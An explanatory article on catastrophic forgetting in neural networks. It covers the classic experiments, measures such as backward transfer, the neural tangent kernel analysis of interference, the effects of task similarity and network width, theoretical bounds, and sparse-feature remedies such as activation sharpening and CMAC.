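# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks, and why sparse features alone do not prevent it

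## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic forgetting is the large drop in performance on earlier data that often occurs when a neural network trains on later data. For example, a network that learns to tell a hundred bird species apart, and then trains only on pictures of a hundred others, will usually do badly on the first hundred. This happens because the network stores everything it has learned in one set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training on the new pictures changes the weights that the old answers depend on. Psychologists who used networks as models of human memory described the effect in 1989 and 1990 and called it catastrophic interference. Today it is studied mostly in continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data that changes over time.

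A task here is a block of training data with its own inputs or labels. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that a network that forgets one task while learning another can learn both if their examples are mixed together. The network therefore has enough capacity for both tasks, but training on them one after the other doesn't find weights that work for both.

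### The network and how it learns

The simplest network that can forget in this way has one hidden layer. An input x, such as the brightness values of an image, feeds into a row of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own incoming weights, adds up the products to get a number z, and applies an activation function φ to z. The results are the network's features, or its representation of that input. An output layer then takes weighted sums of the features to produce the answer, for instance one score per class. With W for the incoming weights and V for the output weights, and leaving out constant offsets:

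h(x) = φ(Wx),  f(x) = V h(x)

Two activation functions come up often. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) maps z to a value between −1 and 1.

Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

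new weight = old weight − η × (derivative of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The derivative for a hidden unit's incoming weights contains the factor φ′(z), the slope of the activation function. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The slope of tanh is 1 at z = 0 and shrinks towards 0 as z moves away from 0 in either direction. When the slope is zero for an input, training on that input does not change the unit's incoming weights.

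The training loss covers only the current examples, so a step can ruin the network's answers on earlier data without raising the loss. Interference is the change that a step on one input causes in the output on another. It can help or hurt, and the neural tangent kernel gives its size to first order.

### The experiments that named the problem

Researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning would disturb old learning in such networks, but they expected the disturbance to be mild. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. McCloskey and Cohen tested this in 1989 by training a network on arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, reports their results. The network first learned the 17 "ones facts", the sums from 1+1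 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. It then trained only on the 17 "twos facts", from 2+1 to 2+9 and from 1+2 to 9+2. Within one to five passes through the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later the score was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of the ones facts right.

In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, human volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as dax with regal) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar pair of lists, it again forgot the first list abruptly.

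Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied the problem using another kind of memory test, in which a subject studies items one after another and must later say whether a given item was among them. Ratcliff trained multilayer networks on items in sequence and found that they rapidly forgot even well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, the networks also often became worse at telling studied items from unstudied ones. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one with memories learned in advance and one that added a context signal, but none fixed both problems.

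These were small networks, and most of them began from random weights, which may be close to the worst case. French also reports that when McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. The new items resembled those the network had already learned, so its weights needed little change. French attributed forgetting to old and new patterns using overlapping sets of hidden units, and the case for sparse features developed from that idea.

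Catastrophic forgetting reflects a trade-off between stability and plasticity that any learning system faces. A table that stores each answer in its own slot is perfectly stable, but it cannot generalise to new questions. A network can generalise because its answers share weights, but this also means that new training can alter old answers. Freezing the weights would stop both the forgetting and the learning. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual workaround, which is to keep all the old examples, shuffle them together with the new ones and retrain the network, often from scratch. This works, but it takes more computation as the data grows.

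### Three test settings

How much a network appears to forget depends heavily on the test. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts tests by whether each test input comes with a label identifying its task. Its standard example, Split MNIST, divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each.

In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task's identity along with each input. It only has to distinguish between the classes within that task, such as whether an image from the first task shows a 0 or a 1, and it can have a separate set of output units for each task. A designer could even eliminate forgetting by giving every task its own network, so the challenge is to share knowledge between tasks.

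In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same while the inputs change, and nobody tells the network which task it faces. On Split MNIST, the network classifies each digit as even or odd. Learning to drive in sunshine and later in snow is another example.

Class-incremental learning adds new classes under a shared output layer, with no task label at test time. After the fifth task, the network must choose among all ten digits. Van de Ven and colleagues trained the same basic architecture in each setting, once on the tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting and once on all the data together. They also did so for Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks. The final accuracies, averaged over tasks, were:

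| Setting | Split MNIST, in sequence | Split MNIST, together | Split CIFAR-100, in sequence | Split CIFAR-100, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task known | 84.3% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 78.8% |
| Same labels, changed inputs | 60.1% | 98.6% | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| New classes, shared output layer | 19.9% | 98.2% | 7.7% | 49.8% |

The 19.9% is telling. A network that got the last two digits entirely right and the other eight entirely wrong would score 20%.

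This setting is the hardest for two reasons. First, classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a training step that raises the probability of a new class lowers that of the old ones, and the loss includes no old examples to counteract this. Second, a network that has learned to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, has never had to tell 1 from 2, which would be a problem even if it forgot nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that this is why methods that only preserve old knowledge fall short here, and that a learner needs some way to compare classes across tasks, such as replay, which mixes old examples into new training.

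Knowing which task an input comes from can also reveal much of the answer. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues note in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) that if each task had only one class, knowing the task would be enough to identify the class.

### Putting a number on it

Most measures of forgetting start from a table of accuracies. Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on the test data of task j after the network has trained on tasks 1 to k in order, and let T be the number of tasks. Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

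average accuracy = [a(T, 1) + a(T, 2) + … + a(T, T)] / T

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, added backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the network learned it:

backward transfer = average of a(T, j) − a(j, j) over tasks 1 to T − 1

A negative value means that later training did harm. Chaudhry and colleagues preferred to measure the fall from the best accuracy that the network ever reached on the task before the final round of training:

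forgetting = average of [highest earlier a(k, j)] − a(T, j) over tasks 1 to T − 1

Take an invented run of three tasks, whose first column shortens an example from Chaudhry and colleagues:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | – |
| Task 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Final average accuracy is (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 3, or about 0.67. Task 1 peaked at 0.80 and ended at 0.50, and task 2 fell from 0.90 to 0.60, so forgetting is 0.30 on each task and on average. Backward transfer is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 for task 1 and 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 for task 2, which averages to −0.25. The two measures differ on task 1 because training on task 2 first raised its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80. Forgetting is measured from that peak rather than from the 0.70 used for backward transfer.

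Average accuracy alone can hide forgetting. A network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that learned the first perfectly and never learned the second. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report a less extreme case, with 20 tasks of handwritten digits rotated by different angles. After one pass through each task's data, a plain network had an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes per task, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40. These results imply that accuracy just after each task averaged about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. With more passes, the network learned each task better but then forgot far more. When the data from all the tasks was shuffled together, five passes gave an average accuracy of 0.89.

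*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that when new classes keep arriving, the forgetting measure counts ordinary confusion between similar classes as forgetting. For example, a network that has learned cats and dogs will make more mistakes on dogs once wolves are added to the possible answers, but a network trained on all three from the start would also mistake some dogs for wolves. Comparing the network with one trained on all the classes at once helps separate this confusion from forgetting.

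### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network can also have the opposite problem and lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small problems in a row. In each one, the network had to tell two kinds of photograph apart. The networks reached up to 88% correct on early problems. By the 2,000th, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layer, and with some learning rates they did worse. Forgetting cannot explain this fall, because each test covered only the problem just learned. In a second experiment, the researchers added classes five at a time and kept training the network on all the old ones. Once it had all 100 classes, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same data.

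The activation slope contributes to this. If a ReLU unit's z becomes negative for every input, its slope is always zero, so no training signal reaches its incoming weights and the unit may stay inactive permanently. Tanh units can stall in a similar way when z drifts far from zero. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Lillo and Cheney (2025) varied the slope on the negative side and found that about 45% of units were effectively inactive as the slope approached zero. Remedies for lost adaptability can worsen forgetting, and vice versa. For example, making the activation function learnable can keep a network adaptable, but according to *Sustaining Plasticity via Learnable Wavelet Activations in Continual Learning* (2026), doing so without constraints brings forgetting back, even where the weights are protected.

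### Lost, or only unread?

A network may still retain old knowledge when its accuracy on the old task is zero. In the one-hidden-layer network, the answer depends on both the features h(x) and the output weights V. If training has changed V but left the features mostly intact, the information is still in the hidden layer, but the output layer no longer uses it correctly. One can check by freezing the hidden layer and fitting a new output layer to the old data. If accuracy recovers, the features still contained the information the task needed. This test needs a comparison with a network never trained on the old task, since even features learned for something else may support decent accuracy.

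An older test from psychology, which goes back to Ebbinghaus, measures how long relearning takes. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to networks and found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often recover the old associations after very little retraining. French notes that later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting is so easily reversed. He also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, so they seemed to have retained nothing from the first.

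The Split MNIST results suggest where in the network forgetting occurs. When the task was known, each pair of digits had its own output units, which later tasks did not train, so the drop from 99.7% to 84.3% must come from changes in the hidden layers. With a shared output layer, accuracy fell much further, to 19.9%. Much of that drop probably comes from how the output layer uses the features, although the two networks were trained differently and their features may differ.

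### Where it matters now

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn from a huge body of general text. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on smaller sets of examples, to suit a particular use or to make them follow safety policies. In the terms above, the general text is the first task and the fine-tuning data is the second. The first task covers a vast mix of abilities, and a developer will notice a loss only in those that someone tested both before and after fine-tuning. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before release, and Dohare and colleagues observe that simply continuing to train on new data as they arrive is usually not effective. The common alternative is to train a new network on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars in computation for a large language model.

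In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the data can shift even if the environment stays the same, because the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, determines what it sees. A simulated robot that has learned to walk well rarely falls, so its training includes fewer examples of getting up again, and later updates can overwrite what it knew about them. Loss of plasticity can also occur in this setting, and a falling reward does not show whether forgetting or loss of plasticity caused it. Dohare and colleagues trained an ant-like robot under constant friction with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. The robot's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode.

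## How does a training step on new data change the answers on old data?

We can use the chain rule to calculate how much a small training step on one input changes the network's answer on another. The same calculation works for training on a whole second task, but it gets less accurate the more training changes the network's features.

### One training step

Put all the network's weights into one long list θ, and write f(x) for the output on input x, assuming for now that there is only one output. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast that output would change with each weight. Now let the network train on a new input x_t. Its loss depends on the weights only through f(x_t), so if L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, the chain rule gives L′∇f(x_t) as the derivative with respect to the weights. A gradient step with learning rate η then changes the weights by

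Δθ = −η L′ ∇f(x_t)

To find what this does to the output on some other input x, multiply each weight's change by the sensitivity of f(x) to that weight, and add up the results:

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ = −η L′ K(x, x_t),  with K(x, x_t) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_t)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the two outputs are sensitive to the same weights in the same way, and zero when they are sensitive to different weights. In a network with one hidden layer, K is the sum of two terms. The term from the output weights is the overlap of the two inputs' features. The term from the incoming weights also depends on the activation slopes.

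The formula has no term for the task. A large K lets the network generalise from x_t to x when x is another photograph of the same bird, but it also changes the network's answer on x when x comes from an earlier task. In a lookup table, K is zero between any two different inputs, so a training step on x_t neither generalises to similar inputs nor changes the answers on other old ones.

Whether the change helps or hurts depends on the errors as well. With the squared loss ½(f − y)², where y is the correct answer, L′ is the error e = f − y, and the loss on the old input changes by about

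−η e(x) e(x_t) K(x, x_t)

If K is positive and both outputs are too low, the step raises both and the old answer improves. If one is too low and the other too high, the old answer gets worse. A negative K reverses both cases. When the old answer is exactly right, e(x) is zero and so is this first-order change, but any movement of the output makes the answer worse, adding ½(Δf)² to the loss.

### A small example

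If the features are fixed and only the output weights train, ∇f(x) is the feature vector h(x), and K is the inner product of two feature vectors. Suppose an old input has features (1, 1, 0) and a new one has (0, 1, 1). They share the second feature, so K(old, new) = 1, while K(new, new) = 2. A training step on the new input therefore moves the old output half as far as the new one.

With output weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the output on the old input is 1, which we assume is correct, and the output on the new input is 0.5. If the output on the new input should be 1.5, its error is −1, and a step with η = 0.5 adds 0.5 × (0, 1, 1) to the weights, making them (0.5, 1, 0.5). The output on the new input is now correct, but the output on the old input has risen from 1 to 1.5.

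Adding 1 to the third weight alone would have corrected the new answer without changing the old one. So some set of weights works for both inputs, but gradient descent doesn't reach it. The new output is equally sensitive to the second and third weights, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount.

### A whole second task

The same reasoning gives a formula for the total change after training on a second task. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, set it out for a network that has learned task A and then trains on task B until its loss stops falling. The symbols are:

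- θ_A: the weights at the end of task A.
- J_A and J_B: tables of gradients at θ_A, with one row for each output on each input. J_A covers the old inputs and J_B the new ones.
- K_AB = J_A J_Bᵀ: the kernel between every old input and every new one. K_BB = J_B J_Bᵀ is the kernel among the new inputs.
- r_B: the errors that the network makes on task B before training on it, i.e. its outputs minus the correct answers.
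- λ: the strength of an optional penalty for moving the weights away from θ_A.
- I: the identity matrix.

Write δ for the total change in the weights. If the outputs change in proportion to δ, the errors on task B after training are r_B + J_B δ, and training minimises

½‖r_B + J_B δ‖² + (λ/2)‖δ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (J_BᵀJ_B + λI) δ = −J_Bᵀ r_B. The matrix on the left has a row for every weight, which may mean millions of rows. A standard identity replaces it with one that has a row only for every new output:

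δ = −J_Bᵀ (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

The old outputs change by J_A δ, so

Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

Read from the right, the formula starts with the errors that task B has to correct. The inverse works out how far to push on each new example, given that the new examples also affect one another. K_AB then carries those pushes over to the old inputs. (With λ = 0 the inverse may not exist. A pseudoinverse takes its place and picks the smallest weight change that fits the new data.)

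In the small example, K_AB = 1, K_BB = 2 and r_B = −1, so with λ = 0 the old output rises by 0.5, as before. With λ = 2 it rises by only 0.25, but the new output also gets only half the correction it needed. The penalty halves both the forgetting and the learning, so the leak is still one half.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, had already derived a closely related expression for any number of later tasks. It uses an overlap matrix to compare the directions in weight space that matter to the old task with those that matter to each new one. The matrix's singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, so the matrix is zero when the sets are perpendicular. The expression adds up the effects of the later tasks before squaring, so one later task can undo damage caused by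 another. Hidekel and Raviv credit this work and present their own contribution as an account of which old outputs change.

### How well does the formula predict forgetting?

Everything on the right-hand side is known before training on task B begins, so one can predict the change and then compare it with the actual one. Hidekel and Raviv made this comparison using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For small networks trained on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs, divided into five tasks), the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was above 0.99.

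If the network's hidden layers are frozen and only a linear output layer trains, the outputs change in proportion to the weight changes, and the formula is exact for squared loss. The researchers confirmed this on Split CIFAR-100 with three large pretrained image networks. The similarity was above 0.9999 for two of them and 0.994 for the third, a ResNet-18. They attributed the ResNet-18's gap to training that had not fully converged.

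The predicted change is also concentrated in a few patterns. Each eigenvector of K_AA, the kernel among the old inputs, is a pattern of change across all the old outputs, and between one and six of these patterns carried 50–90% of the squared change. A few patterns dominate K_AA in any case, which could have explained the concentration. To check, the researchers kept the same kernels but replaced the errors r_B with random ones of the same overall size. On Split-MNIST, the change was spread over an effective 1.6 of 500 patterns with the real errors, compared with 123 with the random ones. So the concentration comes mostly from the particular errors of the new task.

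One likely pattern is that the scores of the new classes rise on every input. In a related test with a shared output layer, a network trained on the digits 5 to 9 without protection against forgetting assigned every test image of the digits 0 to 4 to one of the new classes. Hidekel and Raviv used the dominant patterns to build a function-space method that penalises only changes along those patterns.

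Cosine similarity does not depend on size, so a prediction could have the right direction and still be far too large or too small. The researchers used the overall magnitude of K_AB as a rough forecast of size. Across 30 measurements on Split-MNIST, it ranked pairs of tasks by forgetting quite well (rank correlation 0.88), but on CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.36 and could have been due to chance. They attribute the weaker result to convolutional networks departing further from the linearised regime. The forecast also leaves out r_B, and therefore any difference in how much the network had to learn for each new task, which may also have contributed.

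The important patterns also drift. After four more tasks, the patterns computed for the first task had rotated by an average of 26° on Split-MNIST and 34° on Split-CIFAR-10. Language models pose further obstacles, because full fine-tuning changes the features and the usual loss for predicting words is not the squared error that the derivation assumes.

### Which tasks interfere most?

Doan and colleagues concluded that forgetting grows as two tasks become more aligned, yet training twice on the same task should do no harm. The formula explains both because it multiplies the overlap K_AB by the errors r_B. Similar tasks tend to have a large overlap but leave few errors to correct. Doan and colleagues also note that if the old network already predicts the new task perfectly, training on that task changes nothing.

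An invented example shows how the two factors combine. Take one old and one new input, each with a feature vector of length 1, and let s be the overlap between them. Set the output weights equal to the old feature vector, so that the old output is 1, which is correct. The new output is then s. If the new answer should be y, the formula (with λ = 0) says that the old output will change by s(y − s):

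| Overlap s | New answer should be 1 | New answer should be −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.19 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | +0.19 | −1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

The damage is greatest at intermediate overlap when both inputs require the same answer. If they require opposite answers, the damage increases with overlap and is greatest when overlap is complete, because the tasks then contradict each other.

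*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) describes experiments on photographs in which similarity between tasks seemed to reduce forgetting in one case and increase it in another. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less when the second task also involved objects than when it involved animals. But when the first task had four classes, two of animals and two of objects, a second task on objects made the network forget the old object classes more than the animal classes.

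Their explanation is that similarity has to be measured in the network's features, which depend on what it was trained to distinguish. Training only on objects does not push a network to represent animals differently, so its features for even an animal task are fairly similar to those for objects. The four-class network had to separate the two groups, and its features for animals and objects overlapped less. To test this explanation, the researchers added a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which made the network more likely to represent unfamiliar images differently. This reduced forgetting. They then blended the images and labels of the old task with those of a dissimilar one in varying proportions, and found the most forgetting at intermediate blends.

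Ramasesh and colleagues explain the peak with a model in which the features are frozen after the first task, as in the table. Lee, Goldt and Saxe found a similar peak in networks that learn their features (*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, 2021). They used two small fixed networks, the teachers, to generate the labels for one task each, and trained a third network, the student, on the first task and then the second. The student could have represented both tasks perfectly, because it had two hidden units, where each teacher had one, and separate output weights for each task. Forgetting was mild when the teachers' incoming weights were identical or perpendicular, and worst at angles in between.

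Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can easily give each of two perpendicular teachers its own hidden unit, but has trouble separating teachers that are partly alike. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) builds on this idea by describing a trade-off between re-using a unit that already serves the old task and activating an unused one. At intermediate similarity, the tasks are alike enough that training re-uses the old unit, but different enough that this spoils the old answers.

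Two tasks can also be similar in the features they need but not in their output weights, or the reverse. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling digits up to 4 from larger ones could use the same features with different output weights. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could share output weights. Lee and colleagues varied the two kinds of similarity separately and found the least long-run forgetting when both were complete. But the peak in forgetting during training was smallest with perpendicular features and matching output weights, since even very similar tasks could cause large temporary errors.

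Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, reduce this to a formula for very wide networks with a shared output layer. In a simplified version with fixed hidden weights, the error on the first task after learning the second is

2 × (similarity of relevant features − similarity of rules)

The first term measures how much the two tasks rely on the same features, and the second measures how similarly they use those features. The error is small if both terms are high or both are low, and large if the tasks share their relevant features but apply different rules to them, as in the right-hand column of the table. Shan and colleagues tested this with tasks built from photographs, varying how many images the tasks shared and how many of the shared images changed label. Forgetting after the second task rose with the difference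 between the two terms and did not depend on the overall overlap in input features. This suggests that overlap in features irrelevant to the labels causes little forgetting.

Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity, even where the rules agree. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues derived the exact expected forgetting for linear regression when the second task is a random rotation of the first. Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity when the model had far more weights than it needed to fit the data. When it had barely enough, forgetting fell steadily as the tasks became more alike. According to the review in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2013 study also found that the effect of similarity varied with the activation function.

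### Wide networks and lazy training

The two-task formula assumes that the kernel stays constant during training. Wider networks come closer to meeting this assumption. With the usual scaling, each weight in a very wide layer needs to move only slightly to change the output, so the gradients and the kernel hardly change. This is called the linearised regime, or lazy training. In the limit of infinite width, the formula holds exactly, even though every layer is training.

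Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found that width does reduce forgetting. They trained fully connected networks on five tasks of rotated digits, and convolutional networks called WideResNets on Split CIFAR-100, here divided into 20 tasks with the task known. Each network made five passes through each task's data:

| Network | Width | Average forgetting (points) | Accuracy just after each task | Final average accuracy |
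|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, rotated digits | 32 units | 36.9 | 95.5% | 65.9% |
| Fully connected, rotated digits | 2,048 units | 26.7 | 96.6% | 75.2% |
| WideResNet, Split CIFAR-100 | standard | 37.3 | 81.1% | 47.1% |
| WideResNet, Split CIFAR-100 | 8 times standard | 29.4 | 87.5% | 59.7% |

Capacity alone does not explain this, because extra depth did not help. With about 3.6 million weights each, a 10-layer WideResNet finished at 59.7% and a thinner 28-layer one at 49.4%. In the wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular and the weights ended up nearer to their values after the first task, as one would expect from lazy training.

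But Ramasesh and colleagues also varied width, changing the number of weights by roughly a factor of ten, and saw almost no effect on forgetting. They trained for 30 passes per task, long enough to fit the training data perfectly. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested the effect of training length directly. In shallow networks, forgetting fell steadily as width increased. In WideResNets, greater width reduced forgetting only when training on each task stopped before convergence. The WideResNets' weights still moved a long way even at widths greater than those in common use, so these networks were not in the linearised regime.

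Wenger and colleagues argue that the briefly trained networks seemed to forget less mainly because they had learned less. This explanation doesn't fit Mirzadeh and colleagues' results very well, since their wider networks also did better on each task just after learning it.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, offer a better way to reconcile the results. They point out that a network's laziness depends both on its width and on how its outputs and learning rate scale with width. Under one scaling, which they treat as equivalent to common default settings, wider networks become lazier. Under another, the maximal update parameterisation, the features change by a similar amount at any width. On Split-CIFAR-10, extra width reduced forgetting under the first scaling but not the second. They also repeated Wenger and colleagues' experiment and found that longer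 training with fairly large learning rates changed the kernel more. On this account, width reduces forgetting only when it makes training lazier, and enough training can cancel the effect.

A lazy network barely changes its features, so it cannot adapt them to the data. Graldi and colleagues controlled the amount of feature change through a setting, γ₀, that divides the network's output. With a larger γ₀, the hidden features have to move further to produce the same change in the output. The error kept falling as γ₀ rose towards 1 when all the classes were available together, but when the classes arrived in sequence, the lowest final error came at about 0.1, and above that forgetting rose sharply. The best value was roughly the same at every width they tried, but it depended on the tasks, and strong feature learning helped only when the tasks were very similar.

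The one-step formula still holds in networks that learn features, as long as the steps are small and each uses the current kernel. A forecast made before training on task B can use only the initial kernel, so it misses any interference from features the network learns during that training.

### Bounds on forgetting beyond the linearised regime

Graldi and colleagues also derived equations for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer that does learn its features. The equations describe how the kernel between tasks changes, and they matched the behaviour of finite networks. The computation needed to solve them grows with the cube of the number of examples, and the researchers used just 30 images of digits.

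Another approach is to prove an upper bound on forgetting. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) does this for networks with one hidden layer whose activation function squares its input. Each task consists of four clouds of points, arranged so that no straight line separates the two classes, and different tasks occupy perpendicular directions. Unlike earlier kernel formulas, the bound gives explicit amounts of data, network width and training time that make forgetting vanish. It also implies that more examples in later tasks can reduce forgetting of earlier ones, and the paper's experimental results match this prediction.

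However, this result still relies on lazy training. The required width also grows with the eighth power of the input dimension, so doubling the dimension multiplies the width by 256. These conditions are sufficient, but the proof doesn't cover much narrower networks, which may do just as well.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, drop the kernel altogether and assume no particular architecture. Their starting point is that a small step on a new task changes the old task's loss by about −η times the inner product of the two tasks' loss gradients. They add this up over training and bound what the approximation leaves out. With a constant learning rate η, the expected rise in the old training loss is at most

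−G + ½ β η² M² S

G is the sum of η times the inner product at each new step, so it is positive when the new steps mostly help the old task. S is the number of steps since the old task ended, M is the maximum size of a gradient, and β limits how fast gradients can change as the weights change. Further terms account for the difference between training data and unseen data.

The second term grows with S, so even if the gradients are perpendicular throughout and G is zero, the bound allows forgetting to build up. If the learning rate falls during each task and then resets, this term stays below a fixed limit however long each task lasts. If the rate keeps falling from one task to the next, the term shrinks as the tasks get longer. But smaller steps also slow new learning, which a bound on forgetting does not measure.

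The assumptions are stronger than they look, because a ReLU network violates the limit on β wherever a unit switches on or off. Nobody can know G in advance, because it depends on the path training takes and on the old task's gradients along that path.

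## Why should sparse features help, and how far do they?

If forgetting comes from shared weights, one remedy is to have different inputs use different hidden units. Sparse features partly achieve this, because when only a few units respond to each input, two unrelated inputs will share few of them. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, tried to reduce this overlap through training.

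### Activation sharpening

French measured the overlap between two activation patterns by taking the smaller activation at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For example, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) overlap by (0.2 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. French wanted less overlap than in an ordinary network but more than in a lookup table, with a few highly active units for each input.

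Activation sharpening pushes an ordinary network towards such patterns. It repeats these steps during training:

1. Pass the input forward to the hidden layer and note each unit's activation a, which lies between 0 and 1.
2. Give the k most active units a target slightly closer to 1, a + α(1 − a). Give all the others a target slightly closer to 0, a − αa.
3. Treat the gap between activation and target as an error, and adjust the incoming weights to reduce it.
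4. Pass the input through the whole network and take the usual gradient step.

With α = 0.2, a unit with an activation of 0.6 gets a target of 0.68 if it is among the k most active, and 0.48 otherwise.

French tried this on a tiny network with eight inputs, eight hidden units and eight outputs. The network learned eleven associations and then a twelfth, after which French tested it on one of the first eleven. Its first answer was very poor, so French counted the training cycles it needed to relearn the association, stopping at 500. The averages over twenty runs were:

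| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

Relearning was generally faster when the hidden patterns overlapped less. French also suggested choosing the smallest k for which there are more possible sets of k active units than inputs. Eight hidden units can form 8 sets of one and 28 sets of two, so for twelve associations the rule gives k = 2, which also worked best.

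Sharpening, however, made an old association much easier to relearn, which doesn't mean the network still gave the right answer before relearning.

French reasoned that a gradient step barely changes the weights around a unit whose activation is near zero, so learning a new input disrupts what was learned about an old one mainly through units that are highly active for both. But a new input's activation pattern takes time to sharpen, and training on it can disrupt earlier learning before then, so French recommended a low learning rate with a fairly high α.

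### Features that are sparse by design

Engineers met the same trade-off in the 1970s. *A New Approach to Manipulator Control* (Albus, 1975) described a memory for controlling robot arms called the CMAC (cerebellar model articulation controller), which borrows from a theory of how part of the brain controls movement. In a simple version with one input variable, each input value switches on four cells. Raising the input by one replaces one of those cells with a new one, so inputs 1 and 3 share two cells and inputs 1 and 5 share none. The output is the sum of the active cells' weights, and training changes only those weights. Learning at one input therefore carries over to nearby inputs but not to distant ones.

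Albus called the harmful side of overlap "learning interference". The remedy was to train repeatedly on both overlapping inputs until the cells they didn't share had compensated for the interference. That works only if the old input is still available.

Tile coding, long a standard choice in reinforcement learning, applies much the same idea. It lays several grids over the input space, each slightly offset from the others. An input activates the one tile it falls into in each grid. Four grids of 4 × 4 tiles give 64 features, of which four are active for any input.

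However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Ten variables with 30 levels each have about 590 trillion combinations. Albus avoided needing this much memory by assigning the cells pseudo-randomly to a much smaller one, but this made some unrelated inputs share memory locations by accident.

### Why disjoint features protect old answers

In the CMAC and tile coding, the features are fixed and only a linear output layer learns, so the kernel is again the dot product of two feature vectors:

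K(x, x_t) = h₁(x)h₁(x_t) + h₂(x)h₂(x_t) + … + h_m(x)h_m(x_t)

A term is non-zero only if that unit is active for both inputs. If the active sets are disjoint, K is exactly zero, and a gradient step on the new input leaves the old output as it was. This holds for any loss, any learning rate and any number of steps. It also holds for a shared output layer, because each class's score on the old input changes by that class's error on the new one multiplied by the same K. (The output layer can't have a trainable constant offset, which would act as a feature that is always on.)

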